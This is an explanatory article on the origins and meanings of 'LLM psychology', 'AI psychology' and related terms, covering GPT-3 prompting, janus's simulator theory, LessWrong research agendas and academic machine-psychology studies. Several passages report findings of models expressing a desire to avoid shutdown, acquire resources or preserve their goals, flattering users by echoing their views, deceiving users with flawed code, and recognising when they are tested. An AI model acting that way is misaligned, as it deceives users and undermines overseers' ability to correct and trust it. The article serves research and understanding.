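# 'LLM psychology', 'AI psychology' and 'model psychiatry': where the terms came from and what each group means by them

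## Background, and the early explorers of GPT-3

"LLM psychology", "AI psychology" and "model psychiatry" are names for the study of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in terms borrowed from the study of minds. The vocabulary developed in several places after 2020, and people often use the same word to mean different things. Independent writers spent long hours exploring GPT-3, the model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI, Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 for studying models from the outside, and other writers there later turned this into a research agenda. Academic psychologists test models with the experiments they would use on people, and some use models as stand-ins for human subjects. At the AI company Anthropic, a team that studies models from the inside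 took the name "AI psychiatry" in 2025.

### Basic terms

Suppose someone types just "How are you feeling today?" into a language model. A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, continues with words that might plausibly follow in a document. It might produce the second item on a clinic's questionnaire, or a scene in a novel where a tired nurse replies, and the kind of document can change from one run to the next. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as one consistent assistant character. It will normally reply to the question as that assistant, perhaps saying that it is an AI and offering to help.

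A persona is a character with stable traits that appears in a model's text. The assistant is a persona, and so is the nurse if she appears for long enough to have stable traits. Much of the confusion starts because a person who does "LLM psychology" on the reply could be studying either the assistant or the underlying predictor, which can produce both the assistant and the nurse. A finding about the assistant may not hold for the predictor, and vice versa.

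Methods also differ. Black-box study uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher asks a question a few hundred times, rewords it, places it in different conversations, and records how the replies change. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), a guide for people who give cognitive tests to LLMs, describes the basic procedure as easy in theory, since it requires only a set of questions in ordinary language. The guide focuses on the harder problem of what can be concluded from the answers, and leaves aside the philosophical question of whether a machine can have mental capacities. Interpretability research explains a model from its internal computations, and people often liken it to neuroscience. On that analogy, psychology is the natural name for black-box study, so it is odd that an interpretability team later adopted the "psych" label.

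A search for these terms also returns much that is unrelated to the study of models. Some of it covers psychiatrists' use of language models as clinical tools. AI-M, a psychiatry group at the University of Toronto, for example, develops LLMs that help clinicians and researchers synthesize information and spot patterns. "AI psychosis" refers to human users who develop delusions, or something like mania, during long conversations with a chatbot.

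A search for the exact phrase "model psychiatry" turns up clinical pages like the Toronto one, but none that uses it for the study of models. Some people may still use it that way, but it seems rarer than "AI psychiatry" or "model psych", the Anthropic team's later name, in which "psych" could be short for psychology or psychiatry.

### Gwern and the failed test

The practice is older than the terms. GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, got early access and in June 2020 had it write poems, puns and literary parodies. He published them online with a long commentary on how to get good work out of the model. The page was public by 15 July, when a member of the community site MetaFilter shared it under the heading *The GPT-3 in Your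 MFA* (2020).

Gwern found that it helps to anthropomorphize GPT-3 when writing prompts. Earlier systems needed retraining for each new task, whereas GPT-3 needed a text whose natural continuation was what the user wanted. Gwern therefore advised users to imagine that a person had already written the output they wanted, and to ask how that document would have begun. To get a simple summary, for example, it works well to write that a second grader has asked what the passage means. Wording mattered a great deal. On one standard test of word meaning, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper and above 70% once other people had found better prompts.

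From cases like this, Gwern concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. At each step, GPT-3 assigns a probability to each of about 51,000 text fragments, and a random draw weighted by those probabilities picks one, so any single output is one of a great many possible outputs. A correct answer that is unlikely to come from luck is good evidence that the model has the ability. A wrong answer may result from the random draw, a badly worded prompt, too few examples, or the way the fragments hide spelling and digits from the model. In Gwern's view, the question is whether any prompt works.

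Other users were reaching the same conclusion. The blog post *GPT-3* (July 2020) argues that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work", and supports this with a small demonstration of story openings generated from four slightly different prompts, each run five times.

Gwern's page compares testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child psychologist knows that the child may be frightened or bored, may dislike the tester, or may not speak the language well, and so builds some rapport before trusting the score. A child can easily fail such a test on purpose but is unlikely to do brilliantly by accident. Gwern also cites surveys in which about 4% of respondents may agree that lizard people rule the earth. Those respondents were joking, were careless or had misread the question, and nobody concludes that they lack minds. Gwern asks critics of GPT-3 to rule out the equivalent explanations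 before they declare that it can't do a task.

The date of Gwern's comparison is uncertain. In his *Changelog* he describes his writing as "so incremental", and the GPT-3 page contains remarks about events of March and June 2021, well after the page first appeared. The paragraph on the child psychologist could date from the first weeks or from a later revision, so it is weak evidence that he made the comparison in the summer of 2020.

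In August 2020 two critics of GPT-3, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, published an article in *Technology Review* on its failures at commonsense reasoning. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports the 157 tests behind the article, which covered about 80 distinct examples, almost all tried at two settings of the model. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 tests, failed in 70 and gave flawed responses in 16. Gwern objected to how Davis and Marcus had chosen their questions. By his account, they first looked for failures in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on an altered version of GPT-3, and GPT-3 itself then solved half of the questions that the game had failed. If he is right, the results are a poor guide to how GPT-3 would do on ordinary questions. They are still a fair record of how often it failed on wordings that seemed natural to two experienced testers,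 which is useful to someone who wants to rely on a system.

A drawback of Gwern's rule is that no number of failures can refute a claim of hidden ability if another prompt is always possible. His own work partly addresses this. He tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones, and looked at the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers instead of sampling text. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added. That is much better evidence that the ability is absent than a wrong answer, which could result from random sampling, though it still covers only the prompts he tried.

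It was also unclear whose knowledge a test measured. One early user had GPT-3 play the physicist Stephen Hawking in a conversation and answer simple questions. Asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, "Hawking" said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, in which the questioner politely corrected him and gave the right answer. It would be wrong to say that GPT-3 did not know the answer, or that the character of Hawking did.

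### Janus, Loom and simulators

The writer known as janus did the most with this distinction. Until the summer of 2020, janus was an amateur optics researcher. After hearing about GPT-3 from an old school friend, janus spent hundreds of hours with it, at first through AI Dungeon. In 2021 janus published an essay on prompt programming, which means writing inputs that get a model to do what the user wants. In the essay, janus recommends what janus calls an anthropomorphic approach and insists that this is different from anthropomorphizing the model.

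The argument starts from the fact that people wrote the text GPT-3 learned to predict, and what a person writes next depends on what they intend and know. Guessing how GPT-3 will continue a prompt therefore means thinking about who might have written it. A prompt usually fits more than one writer, so GPT-3's output covers the ways any plausible author might have gone on, each weighted, in effect, by how well the prompt fits that author. Because GPT-3 behaves like a blend of many people, it makes no sense to ask what that blend believes.

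Janus's standard example is translation. If a prompt gives an instruction to translate French to English and then a French sentence, GPT-3 will often add another French sentence, because many documents that begin this way contain a longer French passage. Putting the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it narrows the range of possible documents, so that hardly any plausible text continues with anything except the translation. Janus also notes that, unlike any human writer, the model has little room to reason silently between words and can get stuck in loops on inputs unlike its training data.

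Loom, a tool that janus built, lets a user explore this range of continuations. The user enters a text and chooses how many continuations the model should generate and how long each should be. After reading them, the user picks one and asks for several continuations of that, or goes back and follows a different one, so the texts form a tree. With five continuations at every step, four steps give 625 possible texts, where an ordinary chat window would show one. Janus spoke of the model as generating a multiverse, and used Loom to write fiction and to get a sense of how GPT-3 behaves.

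"Simulators", which janus posted in September 2022, turned these observations into a general claim about what such models are. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, unlike the AI that earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined, which was an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In janus's account, the model relates to the characters in its text much as the laws of physics relate to the things that move according to them. Janus calls these characters simulacra (singular simulacrum). Simulacra can have goals. The nurse in the example above may badly want her shift to end, but it does not follow that the base model wants anything.

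The distinction explains some otherwise puzzling behaviour. A user asks a question and gets a stupid answer, then gets a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. On the simulator account, the model was continuing each text with what was likely to come next, not trying to answer the question, and a good answer was more likely to follow the second prompt.

Chat models were harder to explain with this theory. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two months after the post, and its training had rewarded one coherent, helpful personality. Some readers concluded that the assistant was just a simulacrum that the model now produced almost all the time. Janus seems to have found the change more disruptive than that, and went on to study the personalities and welfare of chat models instead of extending the theory.

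The texts that made this work known did not call it psychology. Gwern wrote about prompt programming and "machine sympathy", and mentioned the child psychologist to make a point about unfair tests. Janus took the main terms from physics and programming, and thought a good method would also need ideas from linguistics and the study of communication. Either of them may have used the word "psychology" in conversation or on social media, but it became a label for the activity later, through other people. Calling the explorers of 2020 the first LLM psychologists therefore applies a later term to them.

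### The "LLM whisperers" and their critics

People came to call janus and a loose circle of like-minded users "LLM whisperers". Their projects include Act I, a Discord group chat where several models and a number of people talk at all hours about whatever comes up. The organizers hope to learn things that a test wouldn't show, such as which models notice nonsense and which keep acting as assistants when nobody wants one. Many in the circle also believe that chat training damages something richer in the base model, and some describe this damage as trauma.

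One critic, who admitted to knowing the circle only from outside, granted that its members were noticing real features of the models, but complained that they credit the simulated characters with too much agency and pay too little attention to the process that generates them. Near-human terms may work well for describing how a character's expression changes with the prompt, but they would stop working if more capable models ceased to be simulators, which this critic expected. A harsher critic pointed out that a model's frequent use of the word "delve" is also a stable trait, but doesn't indicate an underlying want. This critic also complained of leading prompts, which would make the results partly the whisperers' own work.

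On the whisperers' view, as the first critic understood it, a base model has no wants of its own, and only the personas that training or a prompt brings out have them. This answers the charge that the whisperers attribute desires to the predictor, but it leaves open how much a persona's apparent wants explain. On that question, the whisperers have offered little that could be proven wrong. When somebody asked for a bold prediction, the closest thing available was Act I's list of ways it might fail, one of which is that behaviour seen in GPT-4-level models might not carry over to the next generation.

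### "LLM naturalists"

On 28 April 2026, Anna Salamon posted *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* on LessWrong, giving the practice of long, open-ended observation a gentler name. She had spent two months giving introspective exercises to Claude, Anthropic's chat model, and to a small Qwen model on her laptop, and letting them write short stories as a break. Each story was about someone whose skills were of no use in their surroundings, which reminded her of the models' own situation. She took this shared theme as a sign that there is "somebody home", though by this she did not mean consciousness. She compared it to an old tree, which puts out leaves and branches in ways that make sense for it and develops its own character over the years.

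Salamon acknowledged that the models may just have been writing the most typical kind of story, but she thought this unlikely because the pattern did not remind her of many human stories. For comparison, she also checked a story that Claude had written from another person's prompt and found the same pattern. That is only one story, though, and her view of human stories rests on an impression rather than a sample.

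Her commenters worried more about the observer. One feared that people who study models by "going native", like Jane Goodall among the chimpanzees, end up with their judgment "subtly warped" about how meaningful the outputs are, but admitted having only about one and a half cases as evidence, one of them janus. The same commenter recalled the attempts to teach gorillas sign language, in which the teachers turned out to have done much of the leading. Another had spent hours on a passage from LLaMA 2 that read like an insight but never yielded a usable idea. This commenter said that in their experience the effect wears off, and that the way to guard against it is to insist on claims concrete and specific enough to act on. A third thought janus's interactions with the models had produced something on the models' side that functions much like genuine appreciation, but allowed that it might all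 be deception.

Goodall is also a model for the people who defend the method. Larissa Schiavo, quoted in the blog post *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, defines naturalism as naturalistic observation, a largely qualitative method without experiments, in which the observer watches subjects in their own environment and takes notes. The blogger who quotes her sees a difficulty that Goodall faced on a far smaller scale, which is that a model continually adapts to whoever is talking to it. Schiavo answers the charge of collecting anecdotes by saying that good naturalists notice a recurring pattern, name it, and pass the question on to people who can build a controlled test or look inside the model. She thinks observation has become more important lately because of findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

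## 'Model psychology' and 'LLM psychology' as an agenda on LessWrong

Schiavo's naturalists leave controlled tests and the study of a model's internals to other people. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, had proposed a similar division of labour in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (6 May 2022), half a year before ChatGPT appeared. He pointed out that we can learn how people work through empirical psychology as well as through neuroscience, the usual comparison for interpretability. He wanted more people to do the equivalent of psychology on language models, "just by looking at their behavior", and could imagine "AI psychologist" becoming an economically important occupation.

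He thought the job would suit analytical people who love thinking about language but don't love mathematics or computer science, and he offered to consider funding them for a few months. They would start by writing a lot of text with a model's help, to learn its quirks. Then they would run small experiments, such as testing whether the model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", or whether it can give the population of San Francisco and whether a smaller model can too. They could also alter a passage piece by piece and watch how the model's predictions change, which helps to show whether they depend on the passage's meaning or on some superficial cue.

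Shlegeris saw this as compatible with interpretability. In his own interpretability research on a small 12-layer version of GPT-2, he found it much easier to explain a behaviour from the inside when he already had a good idea of which behaviour to explain. He also wanted people who knew the models well to look for inputs that lead them to misbehave, so that developers could train the models on those inputs. He thought this should be one of the techniques for preventing deceptive AI, though he wouldn't rely on it alone. One commenter doubted that it could help, because deception is hard to deal with precisely when the behaviour looks fine. That is a good objection to treating good behaviour as proof of good aims, but it has less force against Shlegeris's proposal to search for inputs on which the good behaviour breaks down.

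Other commenters asked whether the knowledge would last. Shlegeris suspected that models of similar predictive skill learn roughly the same features of English, but said that in general he had no idea. One reader expected facts about particular models to become superfluous within months or years, and only the methods to remain useful.

Another reader suggested that investigators test themselves by predicting which tasks a model would manage. Shlegeris thought this reasonable but perhaps too high-level for much of what he cared about. His example of a good question was how much less reliably a model repeats a name it last saw 100 text fragments ago than one it last saw 50 fragments ago. That question is about the predictor and could be answered without considering any character.

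Commenters made two further suggestions in response to the word "psychologist". One wanted an "AI developmental psychology", which would study how differences in training or design affect behaviour. A medical student who planned to become a psychiatrist said they had introduced themselves several times as a "wanna be AI psychiatrist". This early use of the psychiatric label described a person's career plans, not a way of studying models.

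### From "model psychology" to "LLM psychology"

Shlegeris's post does not contain the phrase "model psychology". The evidence that he coined it is a recollection by Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who took part in SERI MATS 3.0, a training programme for alignment researchers. Feuillade-Montixi wrote in 2023 that he thought Shlegeris had coined the name, because he had heard Shlegeris use it in a presentation during the programme. Someone else may have used it earlier. By November 2023, Feuillade-Montixi had the impression that people in the field used it quite a lot.

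That month he began a series of posts on the subject. In the preface he described psychology as the missing top-down counterpart to interpretability, which works from the bottom up. He defined model psychology as the study of how LLMs simulate the behaviour of "agentic entities", roughly characters that pursue their own goals. In this definition he assumed the view of LLMs presented in janus's "Simulators".

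A commenter objected to this definition, taking "model psych" to mean any black-box study of models, including those that don't handle language. The commenter also thought the definition assumed a debatable theory of what LLMs are and left out questions in which characters hardly matter, such as when a model makes mistakes and what those mistakes reveal about how it predicts. Feuillade-Montixi accepted part of this and changed the name to "LLM psychology", since "model" was too vague. The Anthropic team later used the same short form as the commenter, "model psych".

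The new name didn't settle the harder part of the objection, which the commenter illustrated with a programming session. The text given to the model shows someone starting Python, generating two random numbers, x (about 0.9818) and y (about 0.7501), and displaying them. The text ends after the person types x + y. A real computer would print about 1.7319. If the model continues with some other number, has the simulated Python made a mistake?

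The character here, if there is one, is a Python interpreter, and Python interpreters add correctly. A wrong sum must therefore be the fault of the predictor, which got Python's output wrong. If the text had been a story about a boy who is bad at arithmetic, the same wrong sum could have been an excellent prediction. To tell whether an error is the character's or the predictor's, one has to know what the text was supposed to be as well as what the output was.

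Feuillade-Montixi replied that predictions of tools like Python were interesting but outside his field. He had limited LLM psychology to agent-like characters because he thought their behaviour and the abilities they could use were the interesting or frightening things to study this way. He added that a chat model always answers as the assistant character. To find out what the underlying predictor can do, a researcher has to try enough characters to be sure that a failure doesn't come from one character's preferences. He thought this seldom mattered for arithmetic, at which most characters are about equally good, but mattered a lot for subjects like biology or cooking. Changing the language of the conversation is one way to change the character.

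This precaution is sensible, but it has the same weakness as Gwern's rule about prompts, because there is always another character to try. Oddly, the narrowing also excluded Shlegeris's question about repeated names from the field he had supposedly named, because that question concerns the predictor.

Another commenter wanted the series to state its goals, judge its hypotheses by those goals, and include controlled measurements as well as examples. If the aim was to predict what models can do, for instance, the author should list his predictions before measuring anything, and ideally before the model's release. The commenter thought human psychology was most useful when it made quantitative, controlled predictions, as in cognitive behavioural therapy, and less useful when it relied on personal experience of the subject, as Freud did. The request had some basis in the comments on a companion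 post, which disputed the idea that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. In those comments, Feuillade-Montixi put GPT-4 about 75% of the way from parrot to human. He called this an impression from experience and wanted someone to build a proper measure.

### "Studying The Alien Mind"

The fullest statement of the agenda came on 5 December 2023 in "Studying The Alien Mind", which Feuillade-Montixi wrote with Nicholas Kees, his mentor. They described LLM psychology as a way to form abstract models of an LLM's cognition from its behaviour. A list of behaviours was not enough for them. They wanted to infer the hidden variables that explain why the behaviours occur, and they hoped that interpretability researchers would then look for those variables inside the model. (Thilo Hagendorff had proposed "machine psychology" for similar academic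 work earlier the same year.)

They took their method from the study of animals. Laboratory experiments control conditions tightly but can miss what the experimenter didn't think to measure, while field study picks up much more but risks observer bias. One of their examples is L. David Mech, who helped introduce the idea of the "alpha wolf" and later debunked it after finding that wild wolves lacked the dominance hierarchies of captive ones. They thought machine-learning researchers undervalued field study, partly from a justified fear of reading too much into what a model writes.

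They argued that the two methods can inform each other much faster with LLMs than with animals, because a researcher can save a conversation and replay it. Suppose a chat model has given plain gardening advice for nine messages and then answers the tenth in rhyme. The researcher can run that tenth reply fifty times to see how often rhyme appears. She can then change one thing at a time, by deleting the user's earlier remark about a song or replacing the roses with potatoes. If the rhymes stop only when the remark about the song is deleted, she has a likely cause within the hour and can design a larger experiment around it. A human subject would remember the first attempt, and the experimenter would have had to decide beforehand what to vary. Janus's Loom already allowed this kind of branching, but Feuillade-Montixi and Kees wanted to use branching to test causes.

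They acknowledged that a result may not repeat if a company alters a model without telling its users or adds hidden text to the conversation. What causes a behavior in one conversation may also not cause it in another, so they suggested that researchers might limit their conclusions to the settings they had tested. They also noted that no ethical rules governed experiments on LLMs, and that if models can suffer, such cheap experiments could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

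Their other main demand was for "species-specific" tests. Scientists once believed that humans were uniquely good at recognizing faces, because they had mostly tested other primates on human faces. Primates turned out to be excellent at recognizing the faces of their own species. Feuillade-Montixi and Kees thought researchers were making the same mistake by giving questionnaires designed for people to language models, whose natural habitat they described as a text to be continued.

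Their example of the mistake was Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022). The study used language models to write 154 datasets of test questions, which was cheaper than paying people to write them. Many of the tests asked a model whether it would make a given statement. Human raters judged the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels marking which answer showed the tested behaviour. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, and more often expressed a desire to acquire resources or preserve their goals. Training on human feedback made models express stronger views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

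Feuillade-Montixi and Kees argued that such answers can't be read as a model's beliefs, because the wording of a question affects what kind of answer is likely to follow, and a clever prompt can produce a character with almost any set of traits. They concluded that it makes no sense to study a language model as one coherent entity with a personality. The high agreement among raters shows that the questions were well made, but not what a "yes" from a model means.

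The criticism is strongest for base models, which have no default character to question. It is weaker for the comparison between models with more and less training on human feedback. If answers to the same questions change, the training has changed something, most likely the assistant's usual way of answering. The finding about users' opinions supports the critics' point, because it measures how much an answer depends on who seems to be asking.

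Their phrase "alien mind" also drew criticism. One commenter compared the predictor to a stage that automatically produces lifelike mechanical actors. The actors have human-like minds of a sort, but the stage has no goals, and "mind" is a misleading word for it. The commenter thought it would be a waste of effort to show that the actors share many psychological traits with people, because any good enough replica will, and considered the interesting cases to be those where the replica fails. Feuillade-Montixi agreed that failures are informative and decided to say "cognition" instead of "mind" for now. He still suspected that chat training might add a puppeteer behind the actors. The commenter eventually granted that this could fairly describe training by reward, which can push every character in the same direction, for example towards flattery.

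### Kulveit's three layers

On 26 December 2024 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, published another account of what lies behind the character. "A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology" describes chat models like Claude, whose developers have trained them to have a particular character. The surface layer consists of near-reflexes triggered by certain words or situations, like someone automatically answering "enjoy your meal" with "you too!" Under it is the character layer, a stable pattern that makes some responses far more probable than others. Kulveit compares this to Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is very unlikely to announce near the end of the story that magic is superstition and Gondor should industrialize. The deepest layer, which he calls the predictive ground layer or "the Ocean", is the underlying prediction machinery, which models everything in the conversation, including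 the user.

The layers usually agree, but they can become visible when they conflict. Claude may begin a conversation on a sensitive topic in stiff, cautious language and relax once the context is clear, which Kulveit explains as the character overriding a surface reflex. The ground layer can also override the character. If a novel-length prompt contains invented dialogue in which the assistant behaves quite differently, the model may continue that behavior because the evidence of so much text outweighs the trained character. The wrong sum in the Python session would also come from the ground layer.

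Kulveit's ground layer is close to janus's simulator. But his character layer has a privileged place that an ordinary simulacrum lacks, and it can steer what the rest of the system does, much as a person can imagine other people but has one default self. A year later he complained that readers kept reducing his model to "Simulators", and said that characters had turned out to be deeper and closer to humans than people expected. Anthropic later published a related account, the persona selection model, which treats LLMs as actors or authors that can simulate characters.

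Kulveit's distinction matters for safety tests because, he argues, the same ground layer can support characters with very different degrees of self-awareness. A test of how Claude behaves therefore gives only a lower limit on how much self-awareness the ground layer could support in another character. Kulveit was disagreeing with some researchers who had told him that the risks would be the same whether the character or the ground layer was aware of its own situation.

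The evidence for this is mostly Kulveit's long experience of talking to models. He described the post as closer to psychology than neuroscience, and as a rough sketch that a reader could start using within half an hour. He wrote it with Claude, which helped to phrase the ideas and supplied some of the examples. He also warned that frameworks of this kind tend to be self-fulfilling. A model that is good at continuing patterns will tend to display three layers to someone who expects three, so the theory is hard to check by conversation alone. Evidence from the model's internals could help, but Kulveit did not offer any.

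### A wider label

Editors last changed the definition of LessWrong's *AI Psychology* tag three days after Kulveit's post. The tag covers attempts to understand modern machine-learning systems "from a top down perspective". By autumn 2026 the posts under it included a version of Milgram's obedience experiment run on LLMs, arguments that current models are conscious, and a suggestion that "your LLM needs therapy". Another post was on category theory and interpretability, which the definition seems to exclude.

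People had also begun to use the label for controlled experiments on training. In June 2025 a podcast on AI risk released an episode called *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*. In a later interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Evans as the director of Truthful AI, a nonprofit "studying the psychology of large language models". Evans is best known for work on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. His team trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

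To find the cause, the team changed the training data. The effect disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for flawed code, for instance to use in a computer security class. So both the flaws and the apparent deception of the user mattered. Evans thinks the training changes the personality of the assistant that the model simulates, because a generally malicious assistant is a more probable character than one who is malicious only when writing Python. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a full explanation. Still, the experiment is much closer to the controlled measurement that Feuillade-Montixi's commenter had asked for, and it resembles the "developmental psychology" that someone proposed under Shlegeris's post. In follow-up work, OpenAI also looked inside models and found features associated with bad personas, so researchers were soon studying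 the same phenomenon by both methods.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (20 January 2026), an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout used "psychology" even more broadly, to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and optimization algorithms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give an AI reason to do similar things, such as seek power. TurnTrout was arguing against the view that the danger lies in the set of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. In his example, he stands in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The building prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which he picks.

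Much of what this sense covers is internal, so it is unrelated to black-box study. One commenter thought "psychology" was the wrong word because it suggests human-like minds. TurnTrout at first agreed and asked for a better title, then decided that the word was "pretty good here, despite some flaws". Another commenter said the argument depended on which courses of action an AI is likely to take, and that this needn't be a claim about its internal decision-making.

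Some people kept the older meaning. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes LLM psychology as what researchers have to use until interpretability is complete. But Feuillade-Montixi argued, in the discussion of an August 2024 post, that researchers would still need behavioural study even if they had good tools for looking inside models, because complex systems have behaviour that can't be understood at a single level.

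By then he was calling his own approach "GenAI Ethology", after the branch of biology that studies animal behaviour, and he later settled on "Model Ethology". The 2023 series is now titled *Large Language Model Ethology*, though its first post is still a preface to a sequence on "LLM Psychology". Only three posts appeared. Feuillade-Montixi wrote that he was not satisfied with the rest and had left 80% of it unpublished, but that he planned to release more, based on field studies and on research he had done since.

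## 'Machine psychology' among academic psychologists

Academics had borrowed from the study of animals several years before Feuillade-Montixi took up the word "ethology". In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed "machine behaviour" as an umbrella term for research on all kinds of AI agents, using methods from many sciences, including ethology. This was before GPT-3, when few AI systems could follow instructions in ordinary language. Once models could do that, researchers could give them the same written experiments as human volunteers and compare the answers. Academics usually use "machine psychology" to mean this practice of treating a model as a participant in experiments that psychologists designed for people.

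### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (February 2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics tested GPT-3 on a battery of experiments from cognitive psychology. They wanted to know how GPT-3 solved problems as well as how many it solved, and psychologists have long designed tasks that distinguish between different ways of reaching the same answer.

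"Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3" begins with twelve well-known short problems. GPT-3 got six right, and its six mistakes were all common among people. After reading that a woman called Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, it judged her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. On other problems it did better than most people. In Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7.

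Small changes to the problems undid much of this. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In a problem about a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, GPT-3 had avoided the usual human mistake of ignoring those percentages. But when they asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, it answered 20%. They suspected that GPT-3's training text had included the famous versions of these problems.

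So they turned to tasks that a program generates afresh each time. In more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of the six human biases they looked for. It beat people at a game of repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where its average shortfall from the best available choice was 2.72, against 3.24 for people. But it did not deliberately try the less familiar machine when many turns remained, as people do, and a benchmark that recorded only winnings would not have revealed this difference.

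GPT-3 did worst at causal reasoning. One task was about substances in wine casks. If substance A produces both B and C, then adding B by hand has no effect on C. If B produces A, and A produces C, then adding B makes C more likely. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both cases, so Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct predictions were probably accidental.

They also noticed that GPT-3 began to avoid risk when the task described investment funds instead of slot machines. This might be a sensible response to higher stakes, but it made them ask whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many. Their question recalls janus's point that GPT-3 behaves like a blend of many writers.

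### Two versions of Hagendorff's paper

In March 2023 Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart posted a single-author paper announcing a new field of research called "machine psychology". He wanted to treat models as participants in psychology experiments to find abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. He also advised researchers, when writing prompts, to reword published tests so that a model can't recite the answers, try many versions of each task, and guard against known quirks such as a preference for whatever comes last in the prompt.

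By August 2024, *Machine Psychology* was in its sixth version and had eight authors, including Binz, Schulz and four people from Google DeepMind. In this version, Hagendorff, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues present behavioural experiments as a fruitful direction for research, and much of the text reviews work others had done in the meantime. They keep the advice on prompts and still refer to a "new discipline" in the closing discussion.

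The important change is that Hagendorff and colleagues separate two traditions within psychology. In one, researchers ask subjects about themselves, usually with a questionnaire. Hagendorff and colleagues are wary of this because they think, much as Feuillade-Montixi and Kees do, that the answers describe a model only under a particular set of instructions. They prefer the experimental tradition, in which researchers predict how subjects with and without a certain ability would behave, and add controls to rule out other explanations. Like Gwern in the comparison with a child's IQ test, they warn that a failure may not show that an ability is missing.

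Hagendorff and colleagues study behaviour before internals for mostly practical reasons, though they accept that both approaches are valuable. Users meet a model through its behaviour, so behaviour matters most in the end, and it is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the model's internal workings. Many interesting behaviours appear only in very large models, and behavioural experiments are no harder to run on these than on small ones. Outside academics can also run them on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret, although this reason depends on what companies allow and doesn't apply to researchers who work at those companies.

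### Do human tests measure the same thing in a model?

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) used psychologists' professional standards for judging tests to derive seven requirements for testing language models. A test must be reliable, meaning that its scores are stable when it is repeated or reworded. It must be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. It must suit the kind of input and output the model can handle, and the model must not have seen it before. Anyone who compares several models must show that the test is valid for each of them. Any translation needs its own validation, and other researchers must be able to repeat the procedure.

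Löhn and colleagues applied these requirements to 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023. None met them all, even though any evidence earned the top mark. Most offered no evidence of validity. Only two fully met the transparency requirement, largely because a company can withdraw or replace a commercial model at any time. Reliability can also be misleading, because a model with randomness switched off gives the same answer every time, but that answer shows only a small part of what the model might do.

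Two of the requirements are hard to meet together, because a test that has been changed so that models won't recognize it needs new evidence that it still works. Nine of the studies changed their test material for this reason, but Löhn and colleagues found such evidence for only one of them. They also describe a dispute over theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Michal Kosinski concluded from a standard test that GPT-4 had this ability, but Tomer Ullman got the opposite result after making trivial changes to the questions.

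A word like "anxiety" or "extraversion" may refer to something different in a model, or to nothing, so Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing the scores of people and models for now. This seems too strict for a task like Wason's, where the correct cards are the same for people and models. But it is a fair warning to anyone who infers from similar scores that a person and a model reached them in a similar way.

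### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

The objection is easiest to test on questionnaires, which Max Pellert and colleagues study under the name "AI psychometrics". If a model's agreeableness score measures anything like agreeableness, it should help predict what the model does.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models tests of self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then played a card game that measures risk-taking, paired names from different social groups with good or bad words, stated how confident they were in their answers, and reconsidered moral dilemmas after a user disagreed with them. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people,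 compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to the user.

A bad or misleadingly good score on a sensitive subject could have practical consequences. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral values. Many models changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order, and one small model kept the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism test. The results had initially looked sound because models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

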